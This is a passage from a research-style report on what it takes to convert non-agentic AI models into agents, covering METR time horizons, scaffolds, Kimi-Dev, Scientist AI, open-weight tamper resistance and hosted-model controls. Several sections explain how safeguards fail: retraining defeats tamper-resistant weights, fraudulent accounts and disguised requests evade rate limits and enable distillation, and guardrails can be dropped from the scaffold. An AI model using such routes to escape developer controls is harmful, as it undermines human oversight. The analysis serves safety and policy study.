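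This supports the view that a dependable agent is expensive, but the expense was in working out how to train it. Anyone who could run the model could afford the final training run, and others can now start from the published settings. The unsolved tasks remain a problem because neither the teacher nor more practice supplied the missing skill. The models are also small and, by the standards of 2026, old. A stronger model would succeed more often at the start and so receive more rewards to learn from.

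### METR's time horizons

The main evidence against the view that a dependable agent is expensive is how fast agents have improved. METR gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also done, then fits a curve to the agents' success rate against the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and an agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

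METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If lasting errors occur at a constant rate during a task, a horizon 27 times as long means they became 27 times rarer in 20 months. Anyone who argued in early 2025 that compounding errors would prevent agents from completing day-long tasks was wrong.

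The length of the time horizons is less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

An agent is also far from dependable at its 50% horizon. In a 2025 paper, METR found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long, which would turn 27 hours into five or six if the ratio still holds. METR publishes no figure for 99%, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If lasting errors occur at a constant rate, the 99% horizon would be a sixty-ninth of the 50% one, or about 23 minutes. If horizons also double every 3.6 months, they take 22 months to grow by a factor of 69. On these assumptions, that is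 how long agents would take to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length, not counting safety testing. The true delay could be longer, because a constant error rate predicts an 80% horizon a third as long as the 50% one, and METR found a fifth.

Results from ordinary work are lower still. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how its own researchers use agents. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with what METR's trend would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam's figures put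 the internal horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The predictions are extrapolated from a general index of ability, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks but were 80% reliable only up to roughly 12 minutes, which shows how far apart the two standards can be.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its own capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. Similarly, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, because nobody can quickly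 tell whether an attempt succeeded.

### A bill that the laboratories have already paid

METR's trend shows how good agents have become, but developers had already trained every recent model on it to use tools, so it doesn't show how well those models would have done without that training. METR's own work is small by comparison. It chooses a scaffold, adjusts it on a few trial tasks, runs the agent about a thousand times and checks the results, which normally takes one to two weeks or somewhat longer. Once a model has been trained to use tools, an outside group can therefore have it working as a capable agent within days.

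The pattern of progress suggests that the training accounts for much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where software can check the answers. If general ability were enough to produce agency, progress should have been more even. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of developers' computing and could no longer grow faster than the total. METR's figures for November 2026 show no such slowdown. Either developers still had room to expand this training, or they were getting more from each unit of it. Stronger base models must also have contributed, and the horizons alone don't show how much each cause mattered. Experiments that add agent training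 to a model without it, as Moonshot did with its coding model Kimi-Dev, come closer to measuring what it takes to make a model an agent.

Converting a second model can cost a developer less than converting the first. A developer that left agent training out of its next model would still own the practice environments, the training software and the trajectories from its last one. It would have to pay again for computing and for any adjustments the new model needed, but not for most of the trial and error. Existing agents can also serve as teachers, as the 70B model did for the small one, so people who never paid for the original training can get some of the benefit. Their agents would also inherit the teacher's limits, and on WorkArena the student was still well behind its teacher on tasks it hadn't practised. A newcomer with no environments, no experienced staff and no stronger agent to copy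 would pay the full cost.

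## The view that the cost depends on how the model is built and who holds it

According to a third view, the effort needed to turn a tool model into an agent depends partly on what its developer trains it on, whether the developer publishes its weights, and what customers are allowed to do with it. Someone who holds this view can agree that one model needs only a short program to become an agent while another needs months of training, because developers have some control over which kind they build.

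### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the most ambitious attempt to build a very capable model without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only report probabilities.

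Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and favours theories that predict the data well and are short. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior weight. An inference machine then takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and estimates how probable the answer is by averaging over the theories:

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

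Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well when the shop program's total comes out as 100 instead of 110. Either the code leaves out the sales tax, or the test is running an old copy of the code, so no edit has any effect. If the second theory takes one more bit to state, it gets half the weight of the first, making the weights 2/3 and 1/3. If adding the tax would make the test pass with a probability of 95% under the first theory and 5% under the second, the inference machine should output a 65% probability that adding the tax will make the test pass. Realistic questions involve far too many theories to add up, so a neural network approximates the sum.

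Neither part has a goal in the sense of preferring one future to another. Training adjusts the network towards the probabilities that the data support, and never rewards it for what people do with an answer. The system keeps no memory between questions. It treats a sentence in its training text as evidence that someone wrote it, without assuming that the sentence is true. Bengio and his coauthors hope this will stop it from picking up human drives along with human knowledge, as a model that imitates text may do.

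In a more mathematical paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden aims. Their bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many false safety judgments that all fit together. They expect *C* to be small because training doesn't reward the predictor for causing anything. Nobody can compute either number directly. The bound covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, and Bengio and colleagues list the safety of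 agents built on top of one as future work.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and in September it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, beginning with a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. The 2026 paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the stage that separates observations from claims in the training text. No complete Scientist AI exists yet, so no one can measure what it would take to turn one into an agent.

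The first versions may also differ from the full design. In 2025 the short-term plan was to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and only later to train a system from scratch. A fine-tuned guardrail would probably be about as easy to turn into an agent as the model it came from.

### Models too narrow to convert

A weather model lacks the intelligence that a general agent needs, whatever software is built around it. Some AI weather models use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Forecasters already run such models in a loop, using each output as the next input, and 40 passes produce a ten-day forecast. If connected to a warning system, the same loop could send flood alerts. It could not repair the shop program, because the model can only output quantities such as temperatures, winds and pressures, not file names or commands.

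Narrow models can still be agents within their own field, as self-driving cars are. An agent can also use a narrow model as a tool. For example, an electricity-trading agent might query a weather model every hour, but its ability to trade would not come from that model. Turning the weather model into a general agent would require training a general model, which is the most expensive step in making a general agent.

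Making a model narrow therefore gives firmer protection than any other design choice, but it gives up the abilities of a general model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that most scientific work stays within one field, so narrow models might be enough for much of it. Where they aren't, the 2025 paper proposes making better ones by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This protects people who receive only the small model, but whoever owns the larger one still has a general system that could be turned into an agent.

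### Altering the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so some researchers have tried to make that training fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated attempts to restore dangerous knowledge while they trained the model, and adjusted its weights so that those attempts would make little progress. The safeguards withstood most of the attacks in their tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that modest changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat them. Defenders have to anticipate every reasonable way of training the model, because a single one that works is enough for an attacker.

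Leaving material out of the original training data has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained as good at unrelated tasks and resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical material as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Filtering worked better on larger models, and their largest filtered model did only as well in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about a 7,000th of the computing.

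These results are encouraging for people who want to keep a particular subject out of a model, but the tests used little retraining. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is only twice what Vattikonda and colleagues needed to train their small web agent, and a single modern data-centre chip could do it in about a day. A well-funded group could afford thousands of times more compute.

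Agency is also harder to keep out of training data than a subject is. A developer can remove recorded agent trajectories, logs of command-line sessions and instructions for calling tools, but not every text in which people pursue goals, because that would take out most of history, fiction and technical discussion. It is also hard to make a model resist agent training without making it resist other training. Training a model to fix programs over many steps is much like the training a software company would use to improve a coding assistant, so a safeguard that blocked agent training would probably interfere with the company's training too.

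Another weakness of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* was that they could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, for example after a search. An agent loop with a search tool supplies information this way, and it could supply the instructions for an unfamiliar tool as easily as a fact about biology. Skills such as noticing that an earlier step went wrong are harder to look up, so omitting the training for those might delay conversion more. None of these experiments tried to remove such skills.

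### Keeping the weights on a server

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune the model, inspect customers' training examples, forbid particular uses, limit how many requests each account sends, and close accounts.

Request limits can slow an agent because it makes many requests. If a task takes 200 steps and an account may send 50 requests a day, the task takes at least four days, however good the model is. The host may also recognise an agent from its traffic. A scaffold normally resends a growing history with each step, as Codex does, so the host sees a series of long, overlapping requests, each adding what happened after the last answer. A customer can disguise this pattern by summarising the history as a fresh question, and can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

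Customers can also distill the model without the owner's permission by sending it a large number of questions, saving the answers, and fine-tuning an open-weight model to imitate them. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the customer holds its weights, so the host cannot limit its use or stop anyone from training it further.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged targets included agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, few enough to pass for an ordinary customer's. A limit per account therefore does little unless the host can tell which accounts belong together.

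A copier's gain depends on the kind of model the host offers. Claude works as an agent, so its outputs include examples of agent behaviour that another model can imitate. A hosted tool model would produce answers and explanations but no agent trajectories, so the copier would get a better tool model and still have to convert it into an agent. Leaving agent training out of a hosted model can therefore slow outsiders in two ways, since they can neither use the model as a trained agent nor copy one from it.

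### Asking for the next step again and again

All of these measures are hardest to make work for a system that can answer "what should be done next?" for any goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, with a loop that keeps asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal. Scientist AI's lack of memory would not prevent this, because the scaffold would keep the history.

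Since the inference machine gives only probabilities, the scaffold would also need a source of possible actions. An ordinary language model could suggest some. At each step, the scaffold would then choose the action *a* with the highest value of

*P*(goal reached | history, *a*).

In the shop example, editing the tax line might score highest at first, with a 65% chance of success. If the scaffold makes the edit and the test still fails, that is strong evidence for the other theory, that the test is running an old copy of the code, and the probability of that theory rises from 33% to 90%. Reloading the code would then score higher than another edit. The loop would have recovered from a mistake without being trained to, because the inference machine updated the probabilities correctly on new evidence.

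A good Scientist AI might thus be easier to convert than a chatbot. A system that gave sound probabilities in unfamiliar situations would cope with its own errors better than a model trained on flawless trajectories, and it would not favour an action just because people typically take it. Its owner would need to add less to it the more closely it met its designers' aims.

The scaffold would still need more queries than a model that names its own actions. Comparing 20 possible actions at each of 200 steps takes 4,000 queries instead of 200. Choosing the highest score also tends to select overestimates. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and the estimates of their success have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The action with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 12.5 points better than it is. Exact Bayesian probabilities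 would not have this bias, but a neural network only approximates them. Without a working system, nobody knows how serious such errors would be over a long task.

Even ordinary scientific use comes close to this loop. The 2025 paper describes a repeating research cycle in which Scientist AI proposes theories and helps choose the experiments that would best distinguish between them, and people run the experiments and add the results to the data. If a robotic laboratory ran the experiments instead, the result would be an agent by most definitions, with the goal of reducing uncertainty. LawZero's supporters also expect scaffolds to be used alongside the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes installing a software patch, with Scientist AI forecasting the likely consequences.

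The proposed defence against misuse is to have another instance of Scientist AI check each question and answer. The 2026 paper defines a precise rule for its predictor's guardrail. The system returns no prediction if releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the harm. For example, an answer that doubled the risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 would raise the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. But the guardrail is part of the scaffold, not the predictor's weights, so anyone who runs the weights can leave it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough, and call for laws and treaties as well.

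The host's control over access helps most against outsiders who can only send questions. The host can keep the guardrail on, and an outsider who needs 4,000 questions per task would find it hard to stay under a low limit. But a host that wants to sell the system widely will find it hard to set a limit that stops only agents, because a legitimate customer, such as a laboratory screening drug candidates, might ask just as many questions.

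Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that the developer has published, escapes the host's limits and guardrail. Resistance to further training can still delay them if the model lacks skills that an agent needs. It does not stop them from repeatedly asking the model for the next step in a loop, because the loop does not change the weights. Once it leaks, a general system that already chooses next steps well can therefore be made into an agent with almost no further work, whereas a weather model would not help anyone build a general agent.

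The owner is the hardest to restrain because it sets its own access limits and probably has a copy of the weights from before any tamper resistance was added. It may also have kept the filtered-out text, the practice environments and the staff who know how to use them. Omitting skills from the model delays the owner by the time needed to train them back in, and building only narrow models delays it by the time needed to train a general one. If the model can already output the next step toward any goal, the owner only has to write the loop that repeatedly queries it and carries out each step.

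## How far a loop and tools alone take a model

A scaffold changes what a model can do without changing its weights, so it is the cheapest way to turn a tool model into an agent and usually the first that people try. How much it adds depends on the quality of the scaffold and on how much agent training the model has already had. Most published results don't separate the effects of the two.

### The parts of a scaffold

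Every scaffold gives the model a description of its tools: the name of each, the inputs it takes and what it returns. Without this, the model may request a command that doesn't exist, or write its request in a form the software can't read. Longer lists are not always better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

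If the scaffold didn't run the model's requests, the model could only guess what its code does, and might report that the shop program's total is now 110 when it is still 100. Commands also need a time limit, because one that never finishes would use up the whole attempt. In *Beyond the Model*, a comparison of scaffolds for programming agents, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited each command to three minutes.

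Codex shortens a history that grows too long. If a scaffold doesn't do this, the next request fails or the model can no longer see the original instructions. Hu and colleagues wrote a module that saves long outputs to a file and leaves only the file's location and a short preview in the history. If the history is still too long, the module has a model summarise it.

When a connection times out or the model produces a garbled request, the scaffold tries again so that the attempt doesn't stall. Some models also repeat one action endlessly, or mark a task as finished before they have changed anything. Simple rules can detect both problems and add a hint to the history.

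Permissions like those in Codex prevent damage, such as an agent deleting a shop's order records while fixing its sales tax. They seldom help the agent finish the task, so someone in a hurry to turn a model into an agent could leave them out with little loss in measured ability.

Hu and colleagues measured what individual parts contribute by adding them one at a time to a minimal scaffold. They tested two strong open-weight models on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent must write a whole program from scratch. With the minimal scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.1%. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised these scores by 4.6 and 3.5 percentage points. Specialised sub-agents, which for example compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. The memory module cut the amount of text the models read by more than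 half but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the shortened history left out details that mattered later. All the parts together added 7.4 and 6.2 points.

### From ReAct to a hundred lines of Python

The modern agent loop goes back to ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. In ReAct, the model writes a line of reasoning before each action. The researchers tested it on PaLM, a Google base model with no agent training, with a couple of worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71% of tasks with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% when it acted without reasoning first. In a simulated online shop, it succeeded 40% of the time. A loop and a prompt were enough to turn a base model into a simple agent, though the tasks were short and the environments closed.

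Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It let GPT-4 set its own sub-tasks, search the web and write files, and within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users found that it repeated searches, lost track of its goal, ran up bills and usually did not finish the task. "GAIA: a benchmark for General AI Assistants", published in November 2023, tested it on questions that require browsing and reading files. AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered about 14% of the easiest questions and less than 1% of the mid-level ones, while people answered more than 90% of both.

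SWE-agent, built at Princeton in the spring of 2024, was limited to programming. Its developers tested it on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source software. The agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo it solved 12.5% of the problems, while the best earlier system, which had no loop, solved 3.8%. Much of the gain came from commands the developers designed for viewing and editing files. On a smaller set of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with those commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

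A year later, an ordinary command line was enough. In July 2025 the SWE-bench project announced mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 problems. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model with its own scaffold. The project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, later reported 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

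The jump from 12.5% to 76.8% somewhat overstates the progress. The screened problems are easier than the full set, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns of growing contamination, where test material leaks into training data. But the scaffold became much simpler as scores rose, so the improvement must have come mainly from the models.

### Gains expressed as training compute

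A percentage point on one test is hard to compare with a point on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. Suppose a model that took *C* operations to train scores 50% on a test, and 60% with a scaffold. If a model without the scaffold would need *C′* = 5*C* operations to reach 60%, the scaffold's "compute-equivalent gain" is

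*C′*/*C* = 5.

Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Three of these needed no further training:

- A few worked examples in the prompt were worth more than 26 times the training compute on a test of language understanding.
- Asking the model to reason step by step was worth more than nine times on many tests.
- LATS, an agent scaffold that explores several approaches and learns from failed ones, was worth more than ten times on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It cost about 80 times as much to run.

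Someone who wants one working agent can pay an 80-fold running cost, because a single user's running costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A company serving millions of customers might not pay it.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. HumanEval is also an odd test for an agent, because each exercise is to write one function, so errors have little chance to build up as they would over a long task. The impressive results for tool use involved training. Toolformer, a model that uses a calculator and a search engine, had a gain above 20, but its developers had fine-tuned it to call those tools, using roughly 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

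More recent studies mostly report gains in percentage points on longer tasks, which can be compared with the gain from a better model. Hu and colleagues collected scores from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in OpenHands, a much larger scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released three months later, solved 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. In early 2025, then, switching to the larger scaffold raised the score about as much as switching to the next model.

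### One model in several scaffolds

METR had often heard that its time horizons must be too low because it tests models in simple scaffolds instead of the commercial ones that programmers use. METR (2026) tested this in February. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in a plain ReAct loop. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which sub-agents propose and rate several actions before the scaffold executes the best one. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR suggests that the commercial products may have helped little because they are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

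Machine learning competitions gave a similar result on longer tasks. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours and one high-end chip to train models for 30 past contests. The open-weight model GLM 5.2, run in a single session with a command line and a few small tools, would have won medals in 62.5% of them. The best elaborate scaffold they tested with the same model and hardware reached 47.1%. Adding search procedures or teams of agents to the plain session brought no significant improvement.

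They also measured how much difference the command line made. In one condition, the model wrote a complete program in a single reply, and software ran it and sent back any error message, much as a person would by pasting text into a chatbot. In the other, the model could explore the data, run code and correct it as it went. For the strongest models, having the command line made a larger difference than anything else in the study.

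Other comparisons show wider gaps, and often in favour of the larger scaffold. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Zhang and colleagues collected several more, including one on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, where another research group had software rewrite the scaffold repeatedly and keep what worked. Some of the best-matched results are these:

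| Tasks | Model | Simple or standard scaffold | More elaborate scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 300 problems | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.7% | 34.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| ProgramBench | Qwen3.7-Max | 42.9% | 52.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| Machine learning contests | GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 47.1% | Brilliantov and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
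| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

A badly matched scaffold can hurt performance far more than any of these. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent but 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Anyone converting a model should therefore consider starting with a scaffold built for the intended work, and good ones for programming are free to download.

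Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the same standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by 9.5 points between two scaffolds. But they restrict the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. A scaffold for a tool model would have to make up for the lack of agent training, which could lower its score by much more than 4.9 points.

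Chance also accounts for part of the spread. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 67% to 40% when the scaffold was changed. But Claude Sonnet scored 73% and then 87% in two runs with an identical set-up.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

On SWE-bench Verified, the advantage of OpenHands, the larger scaffold, over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the decline occurred because a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve. But the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that OpenHands fixed also fell, from 29% to 16% to 3%. Hu and colleagues saw the same trend on SWE-bench Pro, where the elaborate scaffold OpenCode added about six points with an older Qwen model and 2.7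 with the newest.

Their harder tests showed the opposite. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in the minimal scaffold. Weaker models couldn't make use of the extra features. Starace (2026) had predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but found otherwise. Across three scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by as much as 28 points on GAIA's middle level, more than the scores of the smaller Claude models. That figure needs some caution because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, the plain loop had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

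A likely explanation is that some parts of a scaffold make up for missing skill, while others do jobs that no amount of skill removes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes detailed instructions and tricks for finding information, which tend to become unnecessary as models improve, from managing the history, which will always be necessary when a task is longer than the model can read at once. The source-code study *Harness Engineering* (2026) guesses that an agent can't work at all without a loop and a tool, that a few basic parts then bring rapid gains, and that further work mostly improves safety and convenience. The results on bug repair fit this well, though the gains seem to level off later when the task is to write a large program from scratch.

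The gains that take little effort matter most for converting a tool model into an agent. Someone wrote a loop that gives a model a command line and a way to read and edit files in about 100 lines of code, and this setup provides most of the benefit that scaffolds can offer on ordinary programming tasks. Careful tuning takes longer, but still only weeks. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models.

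### The effect of earlier agent training

As with METR's time horizons, nearly every model in these comparisons since 2025 had already had training in tool use. Mini-SWE-agent's developers said so little code was enough because model developers, who used to optimise language models for chat, were now optimising them for work as coding agents. Its 65% score is therefore evidence that a model needs little software after agent training, but it doesn't measure how well a pure tool model would do with the same 100 lines.

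The trend towards simpler scaffolds has the same flaw as evidence. Newer models are more capable in general, but they have also had more agent training, and either could explain why they need less help. Brilliantov and colleagues favour agent training as the explanation and offer some evidence. Early "Preview" versions of DeepSeek's V4 models did about as well through the chat interface as with a command line. The final versions, which had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, did clearly better with the command line. If the pattern is general, giving a tool model a command line may achieve little until the model is trained to use it. Brilliantov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since a handful of models isn't enough to establish it.

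Older results avoid the confound of agent training, but they come from weak models. PaLM had no agent training when it played ALFWorld, and GPT-4 had little when users were giving up on AutoGPT. Both could take sensible single steps, but their results don't show what a model with 2026's general ability and as little agent training would do.

The closest modern test is *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran six open-weight base models as agents without changing any weights. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the scaffold presented each task as a half-written log of someone working at a command line, and the model continued the log. When the model wrote a command, the scaffold ran it and added the output to the log. A model that stopped before editing anything, or kept repeating itself, got one hint.

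On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the six models, MiMo-V2.5-Base, solved 37.7% of the problems on an average attempt, and the worst, Gemma4-26B, solved 7.1%. Over eight attempts, MiMo solved 59.4% of the 500 problems at least once, but only 16% (82 problems) every time. Two of the models solved no problem on all eight attempts. A scaffold alone can get a good base model to fix a substantial share of real bugs, but not reliably.

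Even these base models may not be free of agent training, because developers now put recorded trajectories into the text that models learn to predict. Qin and colleagues saw the effect when they tested their own model at several points during its training. After a stage that included questions, answers and instructions but no trajectories, it solved 10.2%. By the end of the next stage, which introduced trajectories, it solved 27.3%. That stage also increased the length of text the model trained on from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, so the whole gain can't be credited to the trajectories.

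The 10.2% is perhaps the nearest available figure for a modern model that has never trained on agents' work, but it comes from a fairly small model. That model also had help, because each log began with a few steps from an instruction-tuned model, which showed how to proceed and sometimes which files to look at. But a real tool model would have had full post-training as a chatbot, and would probably follow the scaffold's instructions better than a base model does.

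A cleaner experiment would start with one strong base model whose developer had removed agent trajectories from its training text. The developer would post-train one copy only for conversation, reasoning and single answers, and give a second copy the same post-training plus agent training. Researchers would run both copies in a thin scaffold and in the best scaffold they could build for each, with equal computing budgets, on new tasks lasting from minutes to days. They would also record how many hours they spent writing the scaffolds.

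Researchers should measure how much of the gap between the tool model and its agent-trained copy a better scaffold can close. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tool model solves 20% of the tasks in the thin scaffold and 35% in the best one, while the agent-trained copy solves 60% in the thin scaffold. Better software then closes 15 of the 40 points, or 38% of the gap, and only training could close the rest. If the tool model instead reached 55% in the best scaffold, the scaffold would nearly replace training, and a developer could convert a held-back model in weeks without changing its weights. The result may differ between short and long tasks, so researchers should report each separately. Moonshot's Kimi-Dev, which learned to fix bugs in fixed stages before it learned to work in a loop, provides part of this comparison.

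## How much training turns a tool model into an agent

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) describes probably the clearest published case of a developer building a tool and then converting it into an agent. Researchers at Moonshot trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software in fixed stages, with an ordinary program deciding what came next. They then fine-tuned it on different numbers of trajectories from an agent to see how few were enough.

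### A repair tool becomes an agent

The tool follows a fixed sequence. The software around the model gives it a problem report and a list of the program's files, and the model names the files that need changing. The software then sends the text of those files in a new request, and the model writes the edit. The model follows the same two steps to write a test that should fail before the repair and pass after it. In the shop program, the model would name the file that computes totals and then, given its text, add the sales tax. If that edit didn't work, the model could not open another file, because the sequence has no step for that.

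Moonshot started from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-72B and trained it in three stages. The first was more text prediction, on about 150 billion tokens built from bug reports and repairs on GitHub. In the second, the model learned to imitate written reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The third was reinforcement learning on the editing step alone, with a reward of 1 if an edit passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. With one repair and one test per problem, the finished tool solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified. When it wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests per problem, and the software kept the repair that did best on those tests, it solved 60.4%.

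To turn the model into an agent, Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate a public set of 5,016 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet works on artificial bugs. They used no reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Running in a loop of up to 100 turns, the model then solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. This is close to the 49.0% scored by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but well short of the 62.3% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in the same scaffold.

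The agent did hardly better than the tool on a single attempt, but it didn't need anyone to lay out the stages, and it could solve a wider range of problems. It solved 74.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, while the tool needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows where the difference comes from. The bug report described a fault in one component, but the cause was in another component that the first was built on. In 40 attempts, the tool never picked the right file. The agent's first edit also failed, but it ran a short script that showed the fault was still there, then listed every component in the chain and found the one with a missing line. Agents made from less well-prepared versions of the model could also try again but never found the cause.

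### Four starting points

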